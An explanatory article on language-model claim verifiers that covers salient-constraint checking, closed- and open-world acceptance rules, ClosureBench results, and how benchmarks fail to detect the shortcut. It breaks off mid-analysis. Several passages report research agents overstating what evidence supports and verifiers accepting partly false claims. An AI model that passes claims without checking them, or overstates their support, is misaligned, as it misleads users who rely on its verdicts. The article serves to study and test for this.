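# Claim verifiers that check only the most prominent part of a claim, and how to test for it

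## What a claim verifier does, and what it means to check only the prominent part

A claim verifier is a language model that takes a claim, usually a single sentence, and judges whether some given evidence supports it. The evidence can be a passage from a clinical trial report, a table, a chart, or a few sentences that a search program has pulled from a larger collection. Computer scientists treat this task as a form of natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text follows from another. They call this relation entailment. Evidence entails a claim if nobody could accept the evidence as true and consistently deny the claim. A verifier that has only a trial report can establish that a claim follows from the report, but the claim may still be false if the report is mistaken.

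Verifiers differ in the verdicts they can return. The simplest have two, entailed and refuted. Those in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) have a third, for evidence that establishes neither. They are instructed not to use outside knowledge and to pay close attention to units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately". The system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) adds a fourth verdict for unresolved conflicts in the evidence. It is also instructed to return a supporting verdict only when there is evidence for the whole claim.

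The difficulty lies in checking the whole claim. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe an easier procedure that a verifier might follow instead. It tests only the most prominent part of the claim and applies the result to the rest. They call this salient-constraint checking, or "the shortcut" for short.

One of the two main uses of verifiers is checking scientific claims against the literature. *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an open-domain setting, in which a program must first find the evidence, from a context-grounded setting, in which the evidence comes with the claim. The context-grounded setting is better for studying a verifier because a wrong verdict cannot result from a bad search.

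The other use is checking what language models write. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes to answer clinical questions, and attaches a word-for-word quotation to each claim. A second model receives the question, the claim and its quotations, and judges how much of the claim the quotations support. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a similar check for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports on what they find. This benchmark compares the content of the reports with the sources they cite.

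In this second use, the verifier often serves as a measuring instrument. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) notes that a reported rate of unsupported citations depends on the verifier as well as on the text being checked. The audit of Reddit's generative search product in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two verifiers on the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a small specialised verifier, classified 28.8% as unsupported, while a general language model acting as judge classified 11.0% as unsupported. We can't tell from this difference which of the two was wrong, or whether either was skipping parts of claims.

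### A claim as a conjunction of constraints

Most interesting claims assert several things at once. A constraint is one condition that a claim asserts. A claim is the conjunction of its constraints, so one false constraint makes the whole claim false.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a breast cancer trial. The evidence is the trial's list of eligibility criteria:

- primary invasive breast cancer, which a laboratory has confirmed from tissue or cells
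- a primary tumour larger than 2 cm
- confirmed overexpression or amplification of HER2, a receptor that drives the growth of some breast cancers
- no earlier therapy for breast cancer
- Japanese women only

A true claim about this trial is that patients must have confirmed HER2-positive invasive breast cancer, with a primary tumour over 2 cm, to take part. Liu and colleagues made the false claim by altering one step in an outline of the evidence. It keeps the disease and tumour size but adds that women who meet these conditions are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background", which the last criterion on the list contradicts.

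The two claims differ in logical form as well as in content. The true claim lists only things that patients *must* have, so it is correct even though it omits two of the five criteria. The false claim describes a group of women as eligible, so any criterion it omits is a possible error. A strict reader could also fault it on prior therapy, since a woman who has already had treatment cannot enrol, however large her tumour is. Liu and colleagues locate the error in the nationality rule alone, which is the criterion the claim openly contradicts.

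A constraint can also fail because the evidence doesn't address it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, give the example of a claim that thermodynamics provides the laws of energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium. The document it is checked against covers only energy conservation and doesn't contradict the rest. They recommend that benchmarks add a label for partial support. Without one, it matters a lot which other label a verifier gives such a claim.

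### Salience, and the shortcut as a formula

To state the shortcut exactly, Liu and colleagues write the evidence as a set of pieces, $E = \{e_1, \dots, e_m\}$, and the constraints of a claim $c$ as a set $\mathcal{C}(c) = \{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$. The salience of a constraint is how directly the evidence bears on it without any need to combine several pieces. The salient constraint, $c^*$, is the one that scores highest:

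$$c^* = \arg\max_{c_i \in \mathcal{C}(c)} \text{salience}(c_i, E)$$

In practice they take this to be the claim's main subject and predicate, provided that a reader can check it in one place, such as a single passage, a table cell or a mark on a chart. Salient-constraint checking, $V_s$, is then the following rule:

$$V_s(c, E) = \begin{cases} \text{Accept} & \text{if there is an } e \in E \text{ such that } e \models c^* \\ \text{Reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

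The symbol $\models$ stands for "entails". In words: accept the claim if some single piece of evidence entails its salient constraint, and reject it if none does. The remaining constraints do not appear in the rule at all. A full check would go through every constraint, combining pieces of evidence where necessary. (Whether silence on one of them is enough for rejection depends on the acceptance rule, closed-world or open-world, that the user has chosen.)

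Given the false claim about the trial, a verifier that uses the shortcut looks up the disease and the tumour size, finds both among the criteria, and accepts the claim without comparing the phrase about ethnic background with the fifth criterion. The same verifier would reject a claim that the trial was for lung cancer, so it does not accept every claim. This description covers only the verifier's verdicts. A model could write a long, careful-looking chain of reasoning and still return exactly the same verdicts as $V_s$.

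Some systems come close to instructing the model to check only the most prominent part of a claim. For claims that have passed a first stage, *CoVer* (2026) instructs the model to check whether the selected evidence directly and independently validates the claim's "central proposition". The same instruction rejects evidence about a different time or scope, so it does not tell the model to ignore the rest of the claim. But a model that took "central proposition" literally could still accept a claim with a false condition at the end of the sentence.

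The definition of salience is less precise than the notation suggests. Nobody computes $\text{salience}(c_i, E)$. Liu and colleagues do not score constraints or ask readers which part of a claim stands out. They count a constraint as salient because they designed the test claim to leave it true and put the error elsewhere. They fix the label before any model sees the claim, so the argument is not outright circular, but nothing independent of how they built the claims confirms that the label is right.

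In the trial, the rule that only Japanese women may enrol is a single line of the evidence. Nobody has to combine anything to find it, so by the wording of the definition it should be just as salient as the rule about tumour size. If the ethnic condition seems less prominent, the reason is its position in the *claim*, where it comes after the main assertion in a phrase beginning "regardless of". The paper's practical gloss on the salient constraint doesn't distinguish how easily the evidence settles a constraint from how much weight the sentence gives it. The two will often agree, but they seem to differ in the paper's own clinical example.

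The result also depends on how a claim is divided into constraints, and the paper gives no general procedure for this. Invasive disease, HER2 status and tumour size occupy three separate lines of the criteria. If they are three constraints, they tie for most salient, and the formula does not specify how to break the tie. If they form one constraint, no single line entails it, and $V_s$ read literally would reject the claim. The idea is still usable, since most readers would agree on which half of the trial claim is more prominent. But someone who tests a verifier for the shortcut should settle what counts as prominent by some independent means, for instance by asking a few people what they would check first.

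### Three benchmarks

Liu and colleagues draw their material from three existing collections of claims, each with a different kind of evidence.

*NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,400 statements by experts about breast cancer trials. Each statement comes with a section of one or two trial reports (eligibility criteria, intervention, results or adverse events) and a label of entailment or contradiction.

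*SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,225 claims about tables in computer science papers, each labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. Its true claims are sentences from those papers.

SciVer has 3,000 claims about 1,113 computer science papers, and the evidence mixes paragraphs, tables and charts. Wang and colleagues label each claim entailed or refuted and sort the claims by the reasoning they require, from reading off one item to analysis that needs expert knowledge. Liu and colleagues use only the claims that require the simplest reasoning, with a single chart as evidence.

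### What a skipped constraint lets through

A verifier that takes this shortcut will mark a partly true claim as verified even when a false condition is attached. How much this matters depends on how common such claims are, and language models produce them without prompting from a tester. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a study of investment reports by research agents, reproduces a claim that Britain's competition regulator accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation in February 2024. The government page cited for the claim confirms that the regulator closed the investigation, but gives the date as 3 November. A verifier that checked only the most prominent part, the closure, would miss the wrong date, which may be what matters to an investor.

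Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied a broader version of the problem, which they call smoothing, where the evidence supports part of a conclusion but the whole conclusion is stronger or wider than the evidence warrants. In one pattern, "scope expansion", a report takes a result from a particular setting and drops the limits, much as the false trial claim drops the nationality rule. In another, "unsupported composition", a report combines claims that are each supported into a conclusion that isn't. For example, one report in their collection asserted that three techniques for making models cheaper to run would together keep very large models fast, but the evidence only covered each technique separately, in certain settings.

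A language model scored each claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues regard a claim as materially misleading if it scores 3 or more, and at least 22% of claims from each of the seven research systems did so on each of four sets of questions. These figures are rough, because a human annotator who scored a sample agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or above. Even with a large allowance for these disagreements, the systems routinely produce partly supported claims, so a verifier will have to check such claims constantly.

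In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 645 claims that carried at least one accurate quotation. The judge found that the quotations fully supported 244 of these claims, partly supported 399, and did not support 2. A verifier that accepts partial support would therefore pass 643 of the claims, while one that requires support for every detail would pass 244.

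Most of the claims in between were probably not false. One, for example, advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave the dose and the purpose without the week. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections again, it found full support for 316 of the 399. Only 9 of the 401 claims that fell short showed "scope inflation", in which a recommendation for one group of patients becomes a recommendation for all of them. Those nine most resemble the false trial claim. In the larger group, the quotation just left out some detail, and whether a verifier should reject a claim for that reason depends on the user's rule for acceptance.

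## Choosing the rule for acceptance: closed-world and open-world assumptions

In the aspirin example, the quotation neither confirms nor contradicts the twelfth week, so the verifier needs a rule about what an omission means. Whoever runs the verifier has to choose that rule. The two usual rules are called closed-world and open-world. The names come from work on databases in the 1970s, and their meanings have shifted since then.

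### What a missing entry means

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) starts with an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. A user who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that the flight doesn't connect them. This inference relies on the closed-world assumption that a positive statement is false if it doesn't follow from the database. Under the open-world assumption, a user may conclude only what follows from the entries, so the user can't tell from the missing entry whether the flight connects the two cities.

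His next example is a table of who teaches whom, with four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four entries: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Asked who does not teach B, most people would answer c and d. Under the open-world assumption the list of answers is empty, because no entry states that c or d doesn't teach B. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well, and in most domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones.

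The closed-world assumption makes those entries unnecessary. Write $DB$ for the database and $P(t)$ for a simple statement that the relation $P$ holds of the things $t$. Reiter imagines that the database also contains the set

$$N = \{\neg P(t) : DB \nvdash P(t)\}$$

which is the negation of every simple statement that nobody can prove from $DB$. A closed-world answer is then whatever follows from $DB$ and $N$ together.

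This works only if the database contains everything there is to know about the relation. If nobody had found out whether a teaches C, the blank in the table would be treated as a no when the answer is unknown. The assumption can also produce contradictions, which matters for evidence in prose. Suppose we know from a trial report only that a patient received drug A or drug B. Neither "received A" nor "received B" follows from the report, so the assumption adds the negation of both, which contradicts the report. Reiter shows that this cannot happen in consistent Horn databases, where no entry offers a choice between positive facts, but scientific prose is not guaranteed to have that form.

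Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, gives the procedural counterpart, in which a program may infer not-$P$ once every possible proof of $P$ has failed. He justifies this step by appealing to a "completed" database, where the entries for a relation define it fully rather than just list known cases.

### Sources that are complete about some things only

Most sources are complete about some things and incomplete about others. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* (Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, 2007) describes a computer science department's telephone list that contains every number of the department's own members but only some numbers of outside collaborators. If someone asks whether Bart Delvaux, a member, has the number 3962836, the answer is no, because the list gives a different number for him. If they ask whether Leen Desmet, a philosopher, has the number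 3212445, the right answer is "unknown", even though the list doesn't include that number for her either.

They call the area in which a source is complete its window of expertise. If $\Psi$ is the condition that defines the window for a relation $P$, the local closed-world assumption is

$$\forall x\,\big(\Psi(x) \rightarrow (P(x) \rightarrow P(x) \in D)\big)$$

Every true statement of the form $P(x)$ inside the window appears in the database $D$. A window that covers everything gives the closed-world assumption, and an empty window gives the open-world assumption.

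Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, had already built this distinction into a program that carries out tasks on a Unix computer. After the program lists all the files in a directory, it records the files and the fact that the list is complete. If it later checks for another file in that directory and finds no entry, it looks for the record of completeness and concludes that the file isn't there. Without that record, it would treat the answer as unknown and might have to look again.

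### The two acceptance rules for claims

Liu and colleagues take over the two names for rules that end in a verdict on a claim. With $E$ for the evidence and $\mathcal{C}(c)$ for the constraints of a claim $c$, as before, their closed-world acceptance rule is

$$\text{CWA}(c, E) = \begin{cases} \text{Accept} & \text{if for every } c_i \in \mathcal{C}(c) \text{ there is an } S_i \subseteq E \text{ such that } \bigwedge_{e \in S_i} e \models c_i \\ \text{Reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

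and their open-world acceptance rule is

$$\text{OWA}(c, E) = \begin{cases} \text{Reject} & \text{if there is an } S \subseteq E \text{ such that } \bigwedge_{e \in S} e \models \neg c \\ \text{Accept} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The closed-world rule accepts a claim only if the evidence, taken together, entails each of its constraints. The open-world rule rejects a claim only if the evidence, taken together, entails that the claim is false. If the evidence doesn't contradict itself, every claim that passes the closed-world rule also passes the open-world rule.

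The closed-world rule differs from Reiter's closed-world assumption. The assumption lets a reader infer more from a source, whereas the rule adds nothing to the source and only sets a stricter standard for accepting the claim. When the evidence doesn't mention a positive constraint, the two have much the same effect, because the assumption makes the constraint false and the rule rejects the claim. But the rule gives the same rejection whether the evidence contradicts the constraint or doesn't mention it.

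The two rules give different verdicts on a negative constraint, such as the claim that the breast cancer trial sets no upper age limit. The list of criteria contains nothing about age. Under Reiter's assumption, the claim is true because nobody can derive an age limit from the list. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, the verifier must reject the claim because no piece of the evidence entails it. The rules would agree if the evidence also included the premise that the list contains every criterion. The formula permits this addition, but a user would have to know that the list is complete and supply the premise.

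The open-world rule also differs from the logic it is named after, but in the opposite direction. When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the answer in open-world logic is "unknown". The rule has only two verdicts, so it accepts the claim instead. Taken literally, it would accept a claim about the moons of Jupiter when the source is a list of eligibility criteria, because nothing in the list contradicts the claim. The rule is sensible for finding errors in a draft but poor for certifying that a source supports a claim.

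"Closed-world" has a third meaning in this field. *Constrained Fact Verification for FEVER* (Pratapa, Jayanthi and Nerella, 2020) uses it for a verifier that relies only on the supplied evidence and ignores knowledge from its training. FEVER is a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia, labelled "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". A verifier that draws on knowledge from training can go out of date. For example, the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon was true only until July 2019.

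To teach models to stay within the evidence, Pratapa and colleagues first trained them on puzzles made of a few facts and rules, such as "Bob is blue" and "Blue people are white". The original puzzles followed Reiter's closed-world assumption, so "Fiona is red" counted as false because it couldn't be proved, and "Bob is not round" counted as true. Pratapa and colleagues relabeled both as "not enough info", so their "closed-world" verifier learns to answer as open-world logic would. On FEVER, a standard model scored 77.3% without this training and 74.8% or 74.3% with it, depending on the version, and the researchers conclude that outside knowledge is useful on that collection. A user can restrict a verifier to the supplied evidence under either acceptance rule.

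### Four claims about one trial

The table below applies the rules to four short claims about the breast cancer trial, whose criteria include invasive breast cancer, a tumour over 2 cm and Japanese nationality. In each claim, the kind of cancer is the salient constraint. The third is a shortened version of the false claim that Liu and colleagues created.

| Claim | State of the evidence | Closed-world rule | Open-world rule | Three labels | Shortcut |
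|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial requires invasive breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. | Supports every constraint | Accept | Accept | Supported | Accept |
| The trial requires invasive breast cancer and recruits patients in Osaka. | Doesn't mention one constraint | Reject | Accept | Not enough information | Accept |
| The trial requires invasive breast cancer and admits women of any nationality. | Contradicts a non-salient constraint | Reject | Reject | Refuted | Accept |
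| The trial requires non-invasive breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. | Contradicts the salient constraint | Reject | Reject | Refuted | Reject |

Accepting the nationality claim is a mistake under either rule, so claims with a contradicted non-salient constraint are good for testing whether a verifier checks every constraint. The two rules disagree on only one of the four claims, the Osaka claim. A verifier that accepts it may be taking the shortcut, or it may have checked both constraints, found nothing against either, and correctly applied the open-world rule.

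A test made of contradicted constraints therefore can't reveal which acceptance rule a verifier follows. Equal performance on both kinds of false claim shows only that the verifier finds contradictions wherever they are in the claim, which a thorough open-world verifier would also do. Liu and colleagues go too far when they state that this result supports the closed-world reading.

Their test claims mostly avoid the ambiguity, since the author who screened them was supposed to keep a claim only if the source clearly ruled it out. The source neither supported nor plainly contradicted most of the claims that were screened out. One published example looks less clear-cut. It extends a model's advantage at one noise level to most of a chart, and the stated fault is a lack of "sufficient visual support", which is a closed-world objection. If the chart doesn't also contradict the claim, an open-world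 verifier would be right to accept it, and the test would wrongly count this as an error.

To learn how a verifier treats omissions, one can move the unmentioned constraint to the front of the claim: "The trial recruits patients in Osaka and requires a tumour larger than 2 cm." An open-world verifier should accept this version as readily as the original Osaka claim. A verifier that checks only the first constraint should accept the original and reject the new version. The comparison therefore tests for a shortcut based on the order of constraints in the claim. It fits the formal definition of salience less well, because a constraint that the evidence doesn't mention can hardly be the one it addresses most directly.

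The three labels preserve distinctions that each two-way rule loses, and a user can convert them into "accept" and "reject" later. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how much can depend on the conversion. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and a second model checked claims from the articles against Wikipedia where Wikipedia covered the subject. It found 68.4% of the claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% neither. The closed-world rule would reject nearly a third of these claims, while the open-world rule would accept nearly 99% of them. Someone who saw only the closed-world rejections might conclude that GPT-5-mini had invented nearly a third of the claims, although the second model found that Wikipedia contradicted only 1.2% of them.

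The label "refuted" was the least dependable of the three. In a sample of 99 verdicts, 33 for each label, a human annotator labeled 24 claims as refuted, compared with the model's 33. These were also single-statement claims. With compound claims, a verifier has to detect the constraint that the evidence doesn't mention, and one that checks only the most prominent part will return "supported" even with three labels.

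### Whether models follow a stated rule

Choosing a rule does little good if the model then applies a different one. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests in isolation whether models apply the rule they are given. It has 320 scenarios, each with a few facts, a few if-then rules and a target statement. Each scenario comes in three versions that differ only in the instruction for missing information (open-world, closed-world or local closed-world), for a total of 960 items. The prompt states the rule for missing information in full and lists the predicates, or kinds of fact, for which the record is complete.

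A program assigns the correct answer in a fixed order:

1. It applies the if-then rules until they yield no new facts. If the target is now among the facts, the answer is "true".
2. If it isn't, and the record explicitly denies the target, the answer is "false".
3. If the target is still missing, the instruction decides. The answer is "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule it is "false" if the target's predicate is on the list of complete ones and "unknown" if it isn't.

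In one scenario, the record states that a piece of software, Service F, passed its unit tests, but it contains nothing about approval. Software may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval. The claim that Service F may go into production is therefore "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. It is also "false" under the local version, because permission to deploy is on that version's list of complete predicates.

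In 128 scenarios the record settles the target outright, so the answer is the same under all three rules. In the other 192 it can change. Belardinelli and colleagues count one of these 192 as correct only if the model answers all three versions correctly. The results, in per cent, are averages over three runs:

| Model | All items | All three versions correct, where the rule matters | Local rule, complete predicate | Local rule, incomplete predicate |
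|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 | 52.43 |
| Mistral Small | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 | 31.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 | 100.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 | 100.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 | 100.00 |

The first column is a poor guide to the second. A program that ignored the instruction and always treated missing information in the same way would score 70% on all items and zero on the scenarios where the rule matters, so Llama 4 Scout's 71.18% is barely better than ignoring the instruction. (Belardinelli and colleagues also report a second fixed baseline with 90% on all items and zero on these scenarios, but their own counts rule this out. At least one wrong answer in each of 192 scenarios leaves at most 768 of 960 correct, or 80%.)

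Under the local rule, the three models in the middle of the table by overall score never treat an incomplete predicate as complete. However, they often answer "unknown" about a complete one, even though the prompt specifies that a missing fact of this kind is false. The published rates imply that this mistake accounts for practically all of Mistral Medium's errors.

This mistake also appears in decisions. When the task was to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium asked for more in 21 to 23% of the cases where the record was already enough to deny the request. With two sources, one complete for certain predicates and one partial, DeepSeek V4 Flash also made the opposite mistake. In about 30% of the cases where a fact was missing from an incomplete source, it treated the fact's absence as conclusive.

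It is uncertain how much of this applies to claim verifiers. The items are symbolic facts generated from templates, with no natural paraphrases, and Belardinelli and colleagues limit their conclusion to whether models follow stated rules. The prompt always lists what is complete, so the models never had to judge completeness, as they would with a real trial report. Liu and colleagues tested none of the six models. The most common error, confusing "false" with "unknown", would often leave a verifier's verdict unchanged, because a positive constraint fails in either case under the closed-world acceptance rule. The confusion would matter under the open-world rule, where "false" means rejection and "unknown" means acceptance, and for negative constraints such as the missing age limit.

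Still, Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the items are clear and that a model can follow such instructions. It would be unwise to assume that a given verifier does so just because the rule is in its prompt. (How prompts that impose the two acceptance rules change a verifier's verdicts is a separate matter, which bears on whether its threshold is too lenient or its reasoning too weak.)

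### Choosing

The choice depends first on which information the source covers completely. An eligibility list exists to determine who may enrol, so a requirement that isn't on it probably doesn't exist. If the list has no age limit, the claim that patients must be under 70 is false, not merely unsupported, and the claim that there is no age limit is true. The same list isn't a complete record of where the trial recruits, so the Osaka claim remains unknown. Similarly, a results table normally has a score for each system and measure it includes, so it shows which of those systems did best. It doesn't show that no other system did better, or that the researchers ran no further experiments.

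Abstracts, search passages and quotations attached to a claim are incomplete almost by definition, because they are selections. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, the closed-world rule would have rejected every partly supported claim based on its original quotations. Most of those rejections would have been fair about the quotations but misleading about the guideline, where the second search found full support.

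What remains is the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a constraint goes unmentioned, and let $p$ be the probability that it is nevertheless true. If a wrong acceptance costs $A$ and a wrong rejection costs $R$, accepting is the better policy when

$$p > \frac{A}{A + R}$$

If a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, a user should accept only when $p$ is above 0.9. The closed-world rule in effect treats $A$ as vastly larger than $R$, and the open-world rule does the reverse.

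The clinical study gives a rough value for $p$. If "true" means that the guidelines fully support the claim, $p$ was 316 out of 399, or about 0.79, in the second search. At that value, accepting all the partly supported claims would do less harm than rejecting them all, as long as a wrong acceptance was less than about 3.8 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. For advice on drug doses it is surely more harmful than that, so the closed-world rule is the better default there. For a tool that marks doubtful sentences for an editor, the open-world rule could easily be better, since an editor who sees too many false alarms will stop reading them.

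A user can often also postpone the verdict and look for more evidence, which is worth doing only if the sources already checked may be incomplete. Golden and colleagues describe a program looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. If the airline has no such fare, and the program has a record that the airline's information on its own flights is complete, calling travel agents is a waste of time. But the program should keep looking if it has only called a travel agent with a partial list.

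## Why ordinary benchmark scores do not reveal the shortcut

Liu and colleagues argue that a verifier's score on a published benchmark can't show whether it follows the closed-world rule, because a verifier that takes the shortcut could earn the same score. They prove this for an idealised benchmark and assert that real benchmarks are built in the same way. The proof needs only a small repair, but the assertion is less well supported.

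### When full checking and the shortcut agree

In the idealised benchmark, the evidence supports every constraint of each true claim. Each false claim, $c^-$, has exactly one constraint that the evidence contradicts. That constraint is the salient one, $c^*$, and the evidence supports all the others:

$$\exists!\, c^* \in \mathcal{C}(c^-) \text{ such that } e \models \neg c^* \text{ for some } e \in E, \quad \text{and} \quad \forall c_i \neq c^*\ \exists e \in E \text{ such that } e \models c_i$$

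Liu and colleagues call this the single-constraint regime. Their Proposition 1 states that in this regime the closed-world rule and salient-constraint checking, $V_s$, give the same verdict on every claim. If a claim is false, $c^*$ fails, so both the full checker and the shortcut, which checks only $c^*$, reject it. If a claim is true, every constraint is supported, including $c^*$, so both accept it.

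The step about true claims has a gap. The closed-world rule lets a verifier combine several pieces of evidence to support a constraint, but $V_s$ requires one piece that entails $c^*$ by itself. If confirming the salient constraint of a true claim takes two table cells, the full checker accepts the claim and $V_s$ rejects it. The proposition therefore also needs the premise that a single piece of evidence settles $c^*$, which appears in the practical explanation of salience but not in the statement of the regime. The proof does not depend on the word "exactly", because both procedures still reject the claim if other constraints fail along with $c^*$.

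When the evidence is consistent, the open-world rule also gives the same verdicts, so a verifier could get a perfect score on such a benchmark using any of the three procedures.

A toy benchmark of ten claims illustrates this. The evidence is again the breast cancer trial's list of criteria, and every criterion on the list appears among the true claims.

| True | False |
|---|---|
| Patients must have invasive cancer and a tumour over 2 cm. | Patients must have non-invasive cancer and a tumour over 2 cm. |
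| Patients must have HER2-positive cancer and no earlier therapy. | Patients must have HER2-negative cancer and no earlier therapy. |
| Patients must have a tumour over 2 cm and HER2-positive cancer. | Patients must have a tumour under 2 cm and HER2-positive cancer. |
| Patients must be women and have had no earlier therapy. | Patients must be men and have had no earlier therapy. |
| Patients must be Japanese and have invasive cancer. | Patients must be Korean and have invasive cancer. |

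A verifier that stops reading at the word "and" scores 100%. Its verdicts would stay the same if someone replaced the second half of every claim with nonsense. If the five errors were in the second halves instead, it would accept all ten claims and score 50%. (Claims of that kind, with a supported salient constraint and an error elsewhere, are what Liu and colleagues call compositionally infeasible.)

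Real benchmarks may include both false claims that get the salient constraint wrong and false claims whose only error is elsewhere. If the second kind makes up a share $q$ of the false claims, a verifier that checks only the salient constraint, and does so perfectly, will get $1 - q$ of the false claims right. The benchmark will expose the shortcut only if $q$ is large enough for the loss to stand out from a verifier's ordinary mistakes.

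### How three benchmarks made their false claims

The usual way of writing false claims is partly a response to older shortcuts. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues described annotation artifacts, patterns that people introduce when they write test sentences and that let a model guess the label without reading the evidence. A year later, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen described models that reached correct answers by relying on rules of thumb about syntax. Designers of later benchmarks tried to remove such cues by wording each false claim much like a true one. This is a sensible precaution, but a small edit tends to change only one thing, and writers often choose to change the main assertion.

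For the original version of NLI4CT, Jullien and colleagues had experts write a true statement about a trial and then rewrite it as a false one of similar style and length. To look for artifacts, they trained BERT, an older language model, on the statements alone. It labelled 60.6% of the test statements correctly. They conclude that few artifacts remain, because its F1 score was below what giving the same answer every time would produce. But its accuracy suggests that some may remain, since guessing would give about 50% on 500 balanced statements. This test can't detect salient-constraint checking, because a verifier that takes that shortcut still reads the evidence.

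The experts' instructions did not limit a false statement to one error or specify where the error should go. They called for statements that a reader could check only by reading several rows of the report, and the average statement had 7.74 relevant lines of evidence. This average is somewhat inflated because annotators had to list the whole section for any statement that something was absent from a trial. The premise that one piece of evidence settles the main assertion probably does not hold for many of these statements.

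The later version fits the proposition better. In *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) added a contrast set, made up of edited statements where each edit has a known effect on the label. They prompted ChatGPT 3.5 to make most of the edits and had people correct them. One original statement says that a trial's treatment lasts 14 days. A "contradiction rephrasing" changes this to an entire year, and a "numerical contradiction" changes it to 3 hours. The test set has 1,500 edits of the first kind and 276 of the second. This statement asserts almost nothing besides the duration, so the altered constraint is bound to be the salient one. Liu and colleagues describe the false claims they took from NLI4CT as contrast-set edits.

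A few of the claims labeled false could be true, unless the human reviewers caught them. Jullien and colleagues label as false every rephrasing that contradicts the original statement. This is valid only if the original is true, and about half of the originals are false.

The contrast set also came with a measure called faithfulness, meant to show whether a model responds to changes in meaning. Among statements the model classified correctly, it measures how often the model changes its verdict after an edit that reverses the label. One system based on GPT-4 scored 0.95. But a verifier that reads only the first half of each claim would score a perfect 1 on the toy benchmark, so a high faithfulness score doesn't rule out the shortcut either.

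For SCITAB, Lu and colleagues asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to reverse the meaning of true claims "with minimum edits", and people then checked the results against the tables. The researchers read 60 of the false claims and recorded why each was wrong:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong result of a calculation | 41.7% |
| Wrong approximation word | 33.3% |
| Claim only partly right | 10.0% |
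| Values that don't match the table | 8.3% |
| Wrong type of operation | 6.7% |

Partly right claims are the most likely to have a supported salient constraint. If all of them do, $q$ is about 0.10, and a perfect shortcut would get 90% of SCITAB's false claims right. The eight commercial models that Liu and colleagues tested scored between 81% and 93% on these claims, so the benchmark can't distinguish such models from a perfect shortcut. The estimate of $q$ is rough because it rests on six claims out of 60, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The published example of a partly right claim is also doubtful. The claim is that one method scores 5 points lower than another on two tests, and a note marks it as wrong on the second. The table gives differences of 6.1 and 4.8 points, so the claim is nearly right about both and closer on the second.

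SCITAB departs further from the premise that one piece of evidence is enough. For example, one false claim gives a model's advantage over another as 5.9 points, and a reader must find two cells and subtract to see that the true figure is 6.2. Lu and colleagues analysed 100 claims and found that checking a claim took 4.76 steps on average, and that 86% of the claims needed at least three. Not every step requires a new piece of evidence, but $V_s$, read literally, would still reject many of SCITAB's true claims. The proposition would apply only if the shortcut were allowed to combine cells when it checks the salient constraint.

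SciVer comes closest to the idealised benchmark, at least in the single-chart claims that Liu and colleagues used, because each requires one piece of information. Wang and colleagues had experts make the false claims by introducing factual errors into their own true ones. The premise can still fail. One of the true claims states that a model scores about 0.37 at a certain noise level, roughly 0.15 above the baseline's 0.22. Changing the 0.37 would also make the stated difference wrong, which would violate two constraints, but the proof would still hold. Changing only the 0.15 would leave both scores correct and make only the difference wrong, and it isn't obvious that the difference is the salient constraint.

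Liu and colleagues report no count of how many standard negatives in any of the three collections meet their premise.

### Higher accuracy on false claims

In 23 of the 24 combinations of eight commercial models and three benchmarks that Liu and colleagues tested, the model did better on the ordinary false claims than on the true ones. The exception was GPT-4o-mini on SciVer. This pattern can look like careful checking, because a verifier that requires support for everything will reject some true claims when it fails to find that support.

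As a hypothetical example, suppose that each claim has four constraints and that a careful verifier recognises support for a constraint 95% of the time, with independent errors. It will accept $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of the true claims. Suppose it also accepts a contradicted constraint 10% of the time. To accept a false claim with one violation, it must make that mistake and also confirm the other three constraints. This happens about 9% of the time, so it rejects about 91% of these false claims.

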